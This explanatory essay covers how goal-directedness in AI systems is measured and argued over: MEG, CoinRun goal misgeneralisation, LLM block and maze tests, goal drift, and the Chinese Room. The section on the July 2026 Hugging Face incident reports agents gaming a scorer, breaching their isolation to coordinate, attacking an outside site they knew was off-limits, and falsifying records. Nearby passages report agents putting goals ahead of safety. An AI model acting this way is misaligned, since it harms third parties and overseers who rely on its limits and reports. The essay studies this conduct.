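A system that always picks the same option gets the maximum score only if that option is always the best or always the worst. If the cheese were always on the left, the mouse that always goes left would score 0.69. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also gets a high score, because its behaviour isn't accidental either. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark such cases.

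The score can be interpreted as the amount of evidence that the mouse is pursuing a goal rather than moving at random. Starting from even odds, each run by the perfect mouse doubles the odds in favour of the goal, so after ten runs they are about 1,000 to 1. If the 80% mouse reaches the cheese in eight runs out of ten, the odds are only about 7 to 1. Larger problems allow higher scores, up to ln *n* for each decision with *n* options, so it makes little sense to compare a chess program's score with a mouse's.

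Their experiments used a grid of 40 squares in which an agent had to reach a corner without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blew it towards the edge. As the researchers made the agent's actions more random, its goal-directedness score fell towards zero. A perfect agent's score also fell when they enlarged the target area, because more policies then succeed, which makes success weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach the target. The score stayed high when they instead searched for the goal that best explained the agent's behaviour, because the agent always headed for the nearest part of the target.

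MEG depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher considers. The mouse that always goes left scores 0 for getting cheese but 0.69 for being on the left. Any system that always responds to the same situation in the same way gets the maximum score if the supposed goal is to perform exactly those actions. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little.

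The measure also doesn't reliably separate means from ends. If an agent can affect next week only through tomorrow, it scores at least as high for tomorrow's state as for next week's. This lets an experimenter gather evidence without waiting a week, but the score doesn't show which state the agent is pursuing. To find out, the experimenter needs to cut the link between them, as Kenton and colleagues do.

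### Three meanings of "its goal"

People who agree that a trained system has a goal may mean different things by "goal". Imagine a warehouse robot that engineers trained by rewarding it for each parcel it delivered to the right bay. The training objective is the reward, and the instruction is what a worker tells the robot to do, such as take a parcel to bay 4. But if bay 4 had a blue sign throughout training, the robot may have learned to look for blue signs. If so, it will deliver the parcel to bay 7 when someone repaints the signs and bay 7's becomes the blue one. The goal its policy pursues differs from both the reward and the instruction, although all three led to the same behaviour until the repainting.

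A system can have a training objective, instructions or a goal it pursues without having all three. The junk-mail filter had a training objective, but it receives no instructions and pursues no goal when in use. Deep Blue had no overall training objective, because people wrote most of its evaluation function. A researcher applying MEG to a system that takes instructions has to treat the instruction as part of the outcome. Otherwise a robot that correctly follows instructions to go to a different bay each time will seem to have no goal.

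Instructions can also come from other AI systems. Levine cites the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which hundreds of AI agents, instructed by another AI agent, took on the goal of hacking the site. Levine also writes that training often fails to give a system its reward as a goal, especially when the system is used in conditions unlike those of its training, and that a theory able to predict a system's goals from its training would be an important advance.

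### CoinRun and goal misgeneralisation

The best-known demonstration uses a simple video game called CoinRun. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game for a different purpose, to test how well agents handle levels they didn't see in training. A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin. The levels are computer-generated, so an agent can train on as many as it needs.

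In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to reach something other than what its training rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that was rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. When researchers tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place, it still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

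The reward was correctly specified, since the agent earned it only for getting the coin. But during training the coin was always at the end of the level, so running to the end earned exactly as much as going for the coin. MEG could not distinguish the two goals on those levels either, because both predict the same moves. Their predictions differ once the coin is moved.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the result and found that modest variety in the coin's position prevented it. An agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level could then find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) showed that the score alone can be misleading. An agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end still collected it in 59.13% of the levels where it was somewhere else, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent picked up coins that were in its way and kept moving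 right, and its small advantage may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

These results bear on whether learning can produce goals that nobody specified. No one told the agent to reach the end of the level, and it was rewarded for doing so only when the coin was there. Samuel could have replied that the programmers supplied the goal indirectly by choosing the levels, but they had intended to reward collecting the coin. A stricter objection is that, under Kenton and colleagues' definition, a frozen policy of this kind is generally not an agent in its own right. "Reach the end" is also only one description of what it learned. "Keep moving right" would fit the same behaviour, and telling the two apart would require levels with an exit on the left, so the experiment shows that the agent's goal was not the coin more clearly than it shows what the goal was.

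### Whether goals are in the observer's description

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from difficulties like this that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Even when a mouse goes to the cheese, its goal could be this cheese, any cheese, an end to hunger, or keeping the cheese from others. Each new experiment rules out some descriptions, but there are always finer ones that it can't tell apart. They hold that a measurement shows how well a particular model fits a system rather than a property of the system itself.

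Abel and colleagues argue for a similar conclusion about agency in general. They take four conditions from earlier work: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue the goal. They then argue that each condition depends on a choice by the observer, and that a system's agency depends on the whole set of choices, which they call a reference frame:

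- The boundary can move. A person using a stick may or may not include the stick, and a thermostat may or may not include its designers.
- The source of an action depends on which causes the observer includes in a model. Kenton and colleagues concede this about their own method, in which leaving out a variable can change what counts as a decision or a goal.
- Some goal fits any behaviour. A broken thermostat that always gives the same output of 20 degrees can be said to want exactly that. Mathematically, a reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with everything a system does, because no action could have earned more.
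- Adaptation depends on which changes count. A fixed policy responds differently to different inputs, but it always gives the same response to the same input.

These points are hard to deny, but they don't make every description of a system equally good. A passenger's speed depends on whether one measures it relative to the train or the ground, but it has one correct value in each frame. Similarly, the mouse that always goes left scores 0 for cheese and 0.69 for the left-hand side, whoever does the calculation. Observers can still disagree about which frame to use. Abel and colleagues suggest that observers might choose frames by how well they predict or explain a system's behaviour, but leave open which principle for choosing is defensible. If prediction or explanation is the standard, a goal of "being a rock" adds nothing to a physical description of the rock.

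Dennett considered a version of the objection. He imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone, without attributing beliefs or desires to them. In a passage quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he answers that the Martians would still miss patterns in human behaviour that are "perfectly objective" but visible only from the intentional stance. John McCarthy, in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), defended the vagueness of such concepts. He thought that terms like "belief" have meaning only within approximate theories, and that it is unfair to demand a definition that works in every conceivable state of the world. On this view, a mouse can want cheese even if nothing determines whether it would also have wanted cream cheese.

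Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's technical examples are less damaging than their general point. They imagine a mouse in a grid without cheese, where wandering at random does as well as anything else, and object that the behavioural definition would count any agent as directed towards things it cannot affect. MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is zero in such cases, and they interpret a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, so the mouse may still be hungry and searching, like the person whose keys are on the train. Rajcic and Søgaard's example of two mice that each respond to what the other will do is stronger. Predicting one mouse then requires a model of the other's model of it, and the calculations quickly become impractical. MacDermott and colleagues already warn that their method may be too slow for large problems even with a single agent.

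If a goal could be read from a system's internals, identifying it might not depend on the observer's choices. Rajcic and Søgaard tested this by training up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then training another model to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. That model did no better than chance. They infer that goals are not directly encoded in weights, since many different sets of weights can perform the same task. The experiment is weak evidence for this broad claim. The networks only sorted data points into classes, and a model trained on more networks, or one that examined them while they were running, might have succeeded.

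Other systems have goals that are easier to find because their designers put them in a known place. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, favour agents that store their preferences as probabilities. An agent that should seek cheese and avoid shocks might assign a probability of 0.9 to observing cheese and 0.1 to observing a shock. It then chooses actions that make its observations match these probabilities, while also gathering information about its surroundings. An inspector can read the numbers and trace how they led to an action. This leaves less room to choose which goal to attribute to the agent, but most trained neural networks have no such list of preferences to read.

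Rajcic and Søgaard still accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. To check whether an AI system is safe, however, they prefer to observe it in realistic simulations with other agents, which would show what the system does without requiring anyone to name its goal. They acknowledge that this method also has a weakness, because people will use AI agents in ways that today's simulations don't include.

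## How goal-directed language models are when tested

A mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time scores much lower on MEG, the measure described in the previous section, than a mouse that always reaches it. The score doesn't show whether the less successful mouse cares less about the cheese or is just worse at reaching it. Language models raise the same problem, because a model that does a task badly may be unable to do better or may not be using its full ability.

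In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tried to separate goal-directedness from ability. They count a model as fully goal-directed if it uses all its relevant abilities towards the goal it is given, even if those abilities are poor.

### Building towers from blocks

The tests take place in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm tall. The model writes commands such as "measure" or "stack", and the program returns the result. Measurements are noisy, with a typical error of 10%, so an 8 cm block might measure 7.2 or 8.8 cm. The instructions mention this and allow any number of measurements.

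| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks of unknown height | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Say how to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing the possible divisions, working out their heights, choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | Build those two towers while some actions go wrong and irrelevant text appears | The same, plus building a specified pair of towers |
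| Combined | Build two equal towers from blocks of unknown height | All of the above |

The separate tests show what the model could achieve in the larger task. For information gathering, the researchers first ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and record its errors. A simulation then adds errors of this kind to the true heights of the blocks in the larger task and picks the two that look tallest. The average over 10,000 simulations is the height the model could reach if it measured as carefully in the larger task as it did in the small one. The score compares this with what the model actually built:

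goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (achievable − random)

Suppose that two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, that the model measures blocks well enough to build one of 18 cm, and that it builds one of 17 cm. Its score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 0.67, because it gained two-thirds of the extra height it could have gained. A model that measures less accurately and could reach only 17 cm would score 1 for the same tower. A negative score means that the model did worse than chance, and a score above 1 means that the separate tests underestimated its ability.

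Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025 and found that most were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, and Gemini 1.5 Pro came close. Even the top two seemed to fall slightly short on tasks that required measuring, although the gap was small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they built a specified pair of towers almost perfectly but did no better than the other models when they also had to decide which towers to build.

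The clearest sign of unused ability was that every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each. It then built a poor tower without taking any more measurements.

The models' records show that they nearly always understood how to approach the task, so poor planning probably doesn't explain the results. Long conversations don't fully explain them either, because the Gemini models generally did better than on the whole task when the researchers took them through the same steps one at a time within a single conversation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still not as good as its abilities allowed.

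The models ranked similarly across all four tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as evidence that goal-directedness depends on the model and not just on the task. But every task involved blocks, so a similar ranking across more varied tasks, such as bookkeeping and travel planning, would be much stronger evidence. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained the models to be brief, so a model that measures each block once may be sacrificing accuracy to keep its answer short.

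Nobody seems to have published a repeat of these tests on newer models. The researchers also had to leave out models that reason at length before answering, because these often invented the program's replies instead of waiting for them. The results are therefore a poor guide to how goal-directed the models of 2026 are, since most of them also reason at length.

### A key that opens nothing

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The model had to move one step at a time to a marked square in a maze drawn in text. The text showed the whole maze, so the model did not need to explore or remember.

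Every step followed a shortest route to the goal in grids without walls, compared with 66.6% of steps in the most maze-like grids. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference. The CoinRun agent in the previous section, which kept moving right whatever happened to the coin, would have failed this test.

Some mazes had a locked door across the route, and the model had to fetch a key to open it. It reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which is rather like devaluing the food that a rat has learned to work for. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17%. Some of these pickups may have been accidental, because the model collected a key whenever it stepped on the key's square. Yet when it strayed from the shortest route, 75% of its wrong steps took it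 towards the key.

The model mostly treated the key as a means to an end and ignored it when it had no use. Arghal and colleagues suggest that training explains why it was still sometimes drawn to a useless key, since keys usually help players progress in games.

### Reading the model's map and plans

A wrong turn in a maze could mean that the model isn't pursuing the goal or that it has misread the maze. To find out which, Arghal and colleagues examined the model's activations, the numbers its units calculate as it processes an input. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict from these numbers what each square of the maze contained.

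The probe identified around 70% of squares correctly, and 75.7% on 11-by-11 grids. Its best guesses for the positions of the model and the goal were off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids, but it was much worse at finding walls. The model therefore seems to encode a rough map that is most accurate about what matters for the task.

The researchers then treated this map as the model's belief and checked whether it could explain the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the steps that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map, as if the model were heading for the correct destination with a bad map. This is suggestive, but there are only four directions, so some wrong steps will fit a faulty map by chance. Overall, the model's steps also fitted the real maze more often (about 87%) than the decoded map (82.5%). The researchers think this is partly because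 they reduced a blurred map to single positions for the goal and the model.

Another probe tried to predict the model's next ten steps at once. Using activations from the end of the model's reasoning, it got the next step right 66.5% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. Activations from before the reasoning worked better for longer plans, but the probe still predicted the first five steps correctly only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get all five right 0.1% of the time, but that is easy to beat because routes in a grid often continue in the same direction. The evidence that the model encodes its next step is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it plans a whole route.

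Probes can also pick up information that a model never uses. To test whether the model used its map, the researchers replaced some of its activations with those from a maze where the goal or the model was somewhere else. The model's choice of step changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, either at the text of the maze or just before the answer. Replacing every layer at the text of the maze is close to showing the model a different maze. The choice did not change when they replaced a single layer at the points where the probes had found the map. Arghal and colleagues accept that they have not established a causal link between the map and the model's behaviour.

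### Goal drift over long runs

These mazes take at most a few dozen steps, but companies want agents that can work for days. A model might pursue a goal well at first but gradually move away from it, which researchers call goal drift.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a fictional investment fund. The prompt set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. Emails and news articles then pushed the model towards profit, but none contained an instruction to change the goal. The drift score is based on the share of the budget that goes into stocks that suit the goal. If this share is 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

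When the prompt simply stated the goal, all the models drifted, with scores from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Adding that this was the model's "one and only goal" greatly reduced the drift. The models had more difficulty when they were told to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of only 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some with a temporary phase of more than 90,000 tokens. Models were generally more likely to keep stocks they should have sold than to buy unsuitable ones.

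When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with filler of the same length, most models drifted much less, so the length of the text was not the main cause of the drift. When they replaced the model's earlier replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. The researchers infer that models tend to copy the pattern of their earlier behavior, but call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

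Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Pressure alone had little effect on these models, which kept to their goal for all 30 steps. But when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, many of them drifted too. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the experiments. Others often identified the right goal but did not fully act on it.

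Unclear instructions were part of the problem. GPT-5-mini stopped drifting in these runs once the prompt stated that the budget included the stocks it already held. A trial in a simulated emergency department suggested that the effect of a bad record depends heavily on the setting.

Drift scores measure how far a model departs from the goal that people have set, so a model can score high while steadily pursuing a different goal. When Menon and colleagues rewrote the goal in the prompt partway through a run, the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old one. Its behaviour was consistent with a single goal throughout, even though it had drifted from its current instructions.

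Longer runs can also fail suddenly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for over 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a "meltdown" loop, from which it rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly linked to the context window filling up, so lack of memory does not seem to explain them.

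### What the time horizon measures

The best-known measure of how long AI systems can keep working towards a result is the time horizon, published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Levine describes it as the difficulty of the hardest tasks that a system completes about half the time. Difficulty is measured by how long a skilled person would take. On a set of software tasks, the horizon rose from seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours in May 2026, doubling roughly every seven months and faster recently. A system with a sixteen-hour horizon doesn't necessarily run for sixteen hours, because it may work much faster than a person.

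Success on such tasks is evidence of sustained pursuit. A programmer who spends two days on a job has to test the code, deal with whatever breaks and then return to the original aim, and an agent that forgot the aim after its first error message would rarely finish. But the horizon would also rise if agents became more skilful without becoming any more persistent. Suppose that a task has *n* steps, that an agent gets each one right with probability *p*, and that any mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is then:

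P(success) = pⁿ

With *p* = 0.99, the agent completes tasks of about 69 steps half the time. Halving the error rate, so that *p* = 0.995, doubles this horizon to about 138 steps without making the agent any more committed to its goal. This is only a rough model, because real agents can notice and correct mistakes, and can also break down abruptly, as they did in the vending-machine runs.

*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) lists four ways an agent can fail at a long task: setting itself the wrong subgoal, misunderstanding the situation, letting an obstacle displace the main goal, or failing to check its work. Only the third is clearly a loss of the goal, but all four lower the time horizon. Everitt and colleagues' method could help separate them by testing an agent on the parts of a long job and working out from the results how well it should do on the whole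 job.

Success on long tasks can also be misleading. A short program can print a thousand digits of pi, which would take a person with a pencil a very long time, but nobody would say the program was pursuing a sustained goal. Completing long tasks is better evidence of a goal when the tasks contain surprises that force the system to find another route.

### The Hugging Face incident

An agent can also keep going when it should stop. *Just Do It!?* (2025) reports that agents operating a computer showed a tendency to put their goal ahead of feasibility, safety or reliability in 80.8% of test cases on average. The small model Qwen2.5-7B showed this tendency in 84.4% of cases but completed the undesirable action in only 21.1%, apparently because it lacked the skill. These findings are consistent with the block tests, where models did too little, because a model can take too few measurements for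 a good result and still carry on with a task it should abandon.

In July 2026, much more capable agents went too far during a security test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had designed the test to study the agents' goals. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

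Each agent had to break into software set up for the test and retrieve data, called a flag, as proof. The test's developers had accidentally made some of the tasks impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to join the attack. OpenAI described one of the models involved, which was unreleased, as highly persistent.

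No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and instructions from another AI agent only partly explain why they did. One agent coordinated much of the wider effort by sending hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced to it. But the agents with impossible tasks already wanted to get the automatic scorer to pass them anyway, and according to Wijk and colleagues, the attack grew out of their efforts to do this. People had supplied the tasks and the scoring, cheating was the only way to pass the impossible tasks, and the agents came to see Hugging Face as a source of information about the scorer.

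Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents' main motive was to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The agents had already found a way to produce the flags, but they believed the scorer would check the record of their work and reject any flag obtained improperly. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not built such a check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they had.

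Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, which counts against the idea that each one cared only about its own result. But their recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and told some that they had no score to lose, so the sacrifice was often small. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in, although they recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought it would be useful to the shared effort, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

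These conclusions about motive depend heavily on what the agents wrote, which may not reflect what caused their behaviour. For this reason, Arike and colleagues measured purchases and sales instead of relying on what models said about their goals. Wijk and colleagues also had about 1,300 very long transcripts to examine, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record.

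The investigation doesn't establish why the agents were so ready to cheat. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs encouraged the misbehaviour. If they did, the agents may already have had a general tendency to seek high scores before the test, and the impossible tasks would have led them to act on it in an unusual way.

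### What behaviour and probes can each establish

The agents' mistake about the scorer shows why it is hard to infer a goal from behaviour alone. An observer who assumed the agents knew how the scorer worked would conclude that they weren't trying to pass, because they could have submitted their flags and stopped. The attack makes sense as a way to pass only if the agents believed in a check that didn't exist. Levine points out that, without further assumptions, the same behaviour always fits many combinations of a goal and beliefs about the world.

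Behavioural experiments can rule out some of these combinations by changing one thing at a time, as Arghal and colleagues did when they removed the door. They can show that a system's actions depend on an outcome, and how strongly, within the range of situations tested. They are less reliable outside that range. For example, several of the models that Menon and colleagues tested seemed immune to drift until they were given another model's record.

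Probes could supply the missing information about beliefs. If a model turns the wrong way and a probe shows that it represents the exit in the wrong place, the error is no reason to doubt that reaching the exit is its goal. But the probes in the maze study tested for the contents of the maze and the model's next steps, not for a goal. The prompt marked the goal square, so a model asked only to describe the maze might encode the square's position just as well. Failing to find something with a probe is also inconclusive. A simpler probe identified only 39.1% of squares on the 11-by-11 grids, and researchers who had tried only that probe might have concluded that the model had hardly any map.

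To show that something inside a model works as its goal, researchers would need to change that thing without changing the prompt or the model's representation of the maze, and find that the model heads somewhere else. This would be strong evidence about what controls the model's behaviour, but the model might still be playing the part of someone with the goal rather than having the goal itself.

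## Strong AI, and whether an emulated goal is a real one

The question of whether a system has a goal or only acts as if it does is part of an older dispute about whether computers can have minds or only imitate them. In 1980, the American philosopher John Searle introduced the usual terms for this dispute, including "strong AI", which has since acquired a second meaning that causes a lot of confusion.

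### The meanings of "strong AI"

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) distinguished weak AI from strong AI. According to weak AI, a computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets researchers state and test hypotheses more precisely. According to strong AI, "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind". On this view, the computer literally understands and has other cognitive states, so its program explains how people think. Searle had no objection to weak AI. In a later version, quoted in course notes from the MIT Open Learning Library, he compares weak AI to using computer models to study the weather.

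Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Most people would say he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't mention this. Schank's program could give the same answer because it had a "script", a description of what normally happens in restaurants. The program was fixed and very narrow, but strong AI is the claim that such a program understands the story, so in Searle's sense the term has nothing to do with how many things a system can do.

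Many writers now use "strong AI" for a system that is as capable as a person in every area. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, used it in 2005 for machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence. The meaning probably changed because "strong" sounds like a description of a powerful machine, and a machine that could do everything people do would be the most obvious candidate for having a mind. "Weak AI" likewise became another name for narrow AI. Russell and Norvig use the terms in a third way in their textbook, which is close to Searle's but makes weak AI a claim about behaviour.

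| Usage | Strong AI | Weak AI |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | The claim that a computer with the right program has a mind | The claim that computers are useful tools for studying the mind |
| Russell and Norvig | The claim that machines that act intelligently are really thinking | The claim that machines could act as if they were intelligent |
| Popular | A system with human-level or general ability | A system for one task or a few similar ones |

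A system that did every job a person can do but had no mind would be strong AI in the popular sense, but it would not support Searle's strong AI. The reverse is also possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* mentions a hypothetical robot with the beliefs and desires of a dog but no understanding of language. If the robot had them because of its program, Searle's strong AI would be true, but nobody would call the robot generally intelligent.

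### The Chinese Room

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside pass him sheets of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and passing other symbols back. He doesn't know that the sheets contain a script, a story about a hamburger and some questions, that the symbols he returns are answers, or that the rules are a computer program. He eventually follows the rules so well that his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still has no idea what the story is about.

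The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for conversing in Chinese that gives an understanding of Chinese to anything that runs it.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore, strong AI is false.

Searle explains the second premise by saying that a program works only with the form of symbols (their syntax), whereas understanding also requires their meaning (semantics). He thinks a program can't by itself produce intentionality, the property of being about something. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, and a desire for a hamburger is about a hamburger. If wanting an outcome also requires intentionality, the argument applies to goals as well as to understanding.

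Searle regards the brain as a machine that thinks, and he accepts that people might one day build another. He concludes only that running a program is never enough by itself to make a machine think.

According to the systems reply, the man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the symbols and the scratch paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything, do the work in his head and leave the room. The system would then be entirely inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

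Some critics respond that Searle's head would then contain a second mind. In David Cole's version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, someone asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would describe someone other than Searle, with memories and opinions that came from the program. For Searle, this supposed second mind knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He adds that if processing information were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too. The disagreement depends on whether any understanding produced in Searle's head would have to be his own. The thought experiment can't settle this, because it shows only what Searle himself would notice.

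The robot reply is that the program needs a body. With a camera to see hamburgers and arms to pick them up, a computer could connect the word "hamburger" to actual hamburgers. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes. He also points out that anyone who makes this reply has given up strong AI as he defined it, because they accept that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding. That seems right, but someone could agree and still expect robots to understand language.

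The brain simulator reply proposes a program that simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle responds by replacing the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. When he turns the right valves, the Chinese answer comes out, but neither he nor the pipes understand Chinese. Searle argues that the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's causal power to produce mental states. He accepts that brains made of other materials, such as a Martian's, might have this power. But he doesn't identify which features of the brain provide it, so nobody can check whether a computer chip lacks them.

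Searle's argument is stronger against a machine that only looks up its replies in an enormous table, like the imaginary one for a frozen language model. A clerk could find the right row without understanding anything in it. Some of Searle's critics agree with him about this case. Ned Block, who was among the first to press the systems reply, argued in 1981 that such a machine would have no intelligence of its own, however well it conversed. If he is right, whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its answers, not just on how good they are.

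The argument applies to language models as well as to handwritten programs like Schank's. Searle could have a model's weights in the room and do its calculations with a pencil. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 billion multiplications and additions for each token, so at one operation a second he would take more than 4,000 years to produce one, and he would learn no Chinese by doing it. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* objects that language models, unlike the programs of 1980, connect words to meanings. They represent each word as a list of numbers, and words with related meanings tend to have similar lists. Searle could answer that these are just more symbols. But that timescale is a reason to be careful with the thought experiment, because few people have reliable intuitions about a process so unlike anything they have seen.

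### When a simulation is the real thing

Searle writes that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched, and he sees no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. He assumes that simulating a thing doesn't produce it.

The premise is clearly true of storms. A storm consists of moving air and water, and the computer contains only numbers that describe them.

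The distinction between simulating something and doing it doesn't work as well for calculation. If someone enters 7 × 8 into a program that simulates a pocket calculator, it displays 56, and she can use the answer to pay a bill. It is hard to see what a real multiplication would add. Chess is similar. Turing once wrote a chess program that a person could carry out on paper without knowing what the moves meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the question of whether a computer running the same program would be playing chess or merely simulating it, but an opponent it checkmated would have lost in either case.

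The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains that, on the weak AI view, a computer's calculation is only "as-if calculation". However, Searle himself writes that his adding machine has "calculating capacities, but no intentionality", and that a computer that prints "4" has no idea that this means 4. This suggests that a machine can really calculate without understanding numbers. If so, the premise has exceptions, because a good enough simulation of a calculator has the same capacity as the calculator.

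In 1985, the American philosopher John Haugeland compared simulated diamonds with synthetic ones. A simulated diamond, such as a piece of cut glass, only looks like a diamond. A synthetic diamond is made in a factory, but it is a real diamond because it has the same crystal of carbon atoms as one from a mine. Whether an artificial copy is real depends on whether it has the property that defines the original. For a storm that property is physical, while for a calculation it is the relation between the input and output numbers.

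For some things, origin also matters. Daniel Dennett gives the example of a chemically perfect copy of Château Latour, which is still a fake because the name belongs to wine from a particular vineyard, whereas vodka is real vodka whoever makes it. Russell and Norvig comment that convention settles such cases, but there is no convention for artificial minds.

Whether an emulated goal is real therefore depends on what a goal is. If a system has a goal when an outcome explains what it does and it finds another route when the first is blocked, then a system that emulates a goal well enough has that goal, just as the simulated calculator calculates. If a goal must also be a conscious wish, or a state that only something with a brain's causal powers can produce, the emulated goal may be only an imitation, like the cut glass. If a goal is real only when the system acquired it in the right way, the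 emulated goal may be more like the wine.

Searle would choose the second answer. He says we describe thermostats and automatic doors as perceiving or knowing things because tools extend our own purposes, and he takes these descriptions as metaphors. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, similarly distinguish "as-if" descriptions of a system's goals from claims that it has real intentions. They propose the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue specified goals with some autonomy, without assuming that it has human-like intentions or motives. The term is convenient for describing what a system does, but it leaves open whether having a goal requires anything more.

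### The argument from imitation

Many people think that language models only act out goals, and their reasoning usually goes something like this:

1. Developers train language models to imitate text.
2. People with goals wrote the text.
3. A system that learned to imitate people with goals acts out goals without having any.
4. Therefore, a language model only acts out goals.

The third step needs the most support because it moves from how a system acquired its behaviour to whether it has a goal. People acquire many real goals by imitation. A girl may take up the violin because her sister plays it and later want very much to play well. The argument therefore needs a reason to think a model's goals are different, and the best versions propose one.

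*Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares a chatbot to an actor improvising a character. On this view, we can say that the character "believes" or "wants" something without attributing beliefs and desires to the model in the full human sense. The paper gives the example of twenty questions, in which a human player thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot may say that it has thought of an object and answer each question consistently, but if the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that fits the same clues. So it may never have settled on one. By analogy, a model could write "I want to finish this report" because its character would say that, without being committed to finishing it.

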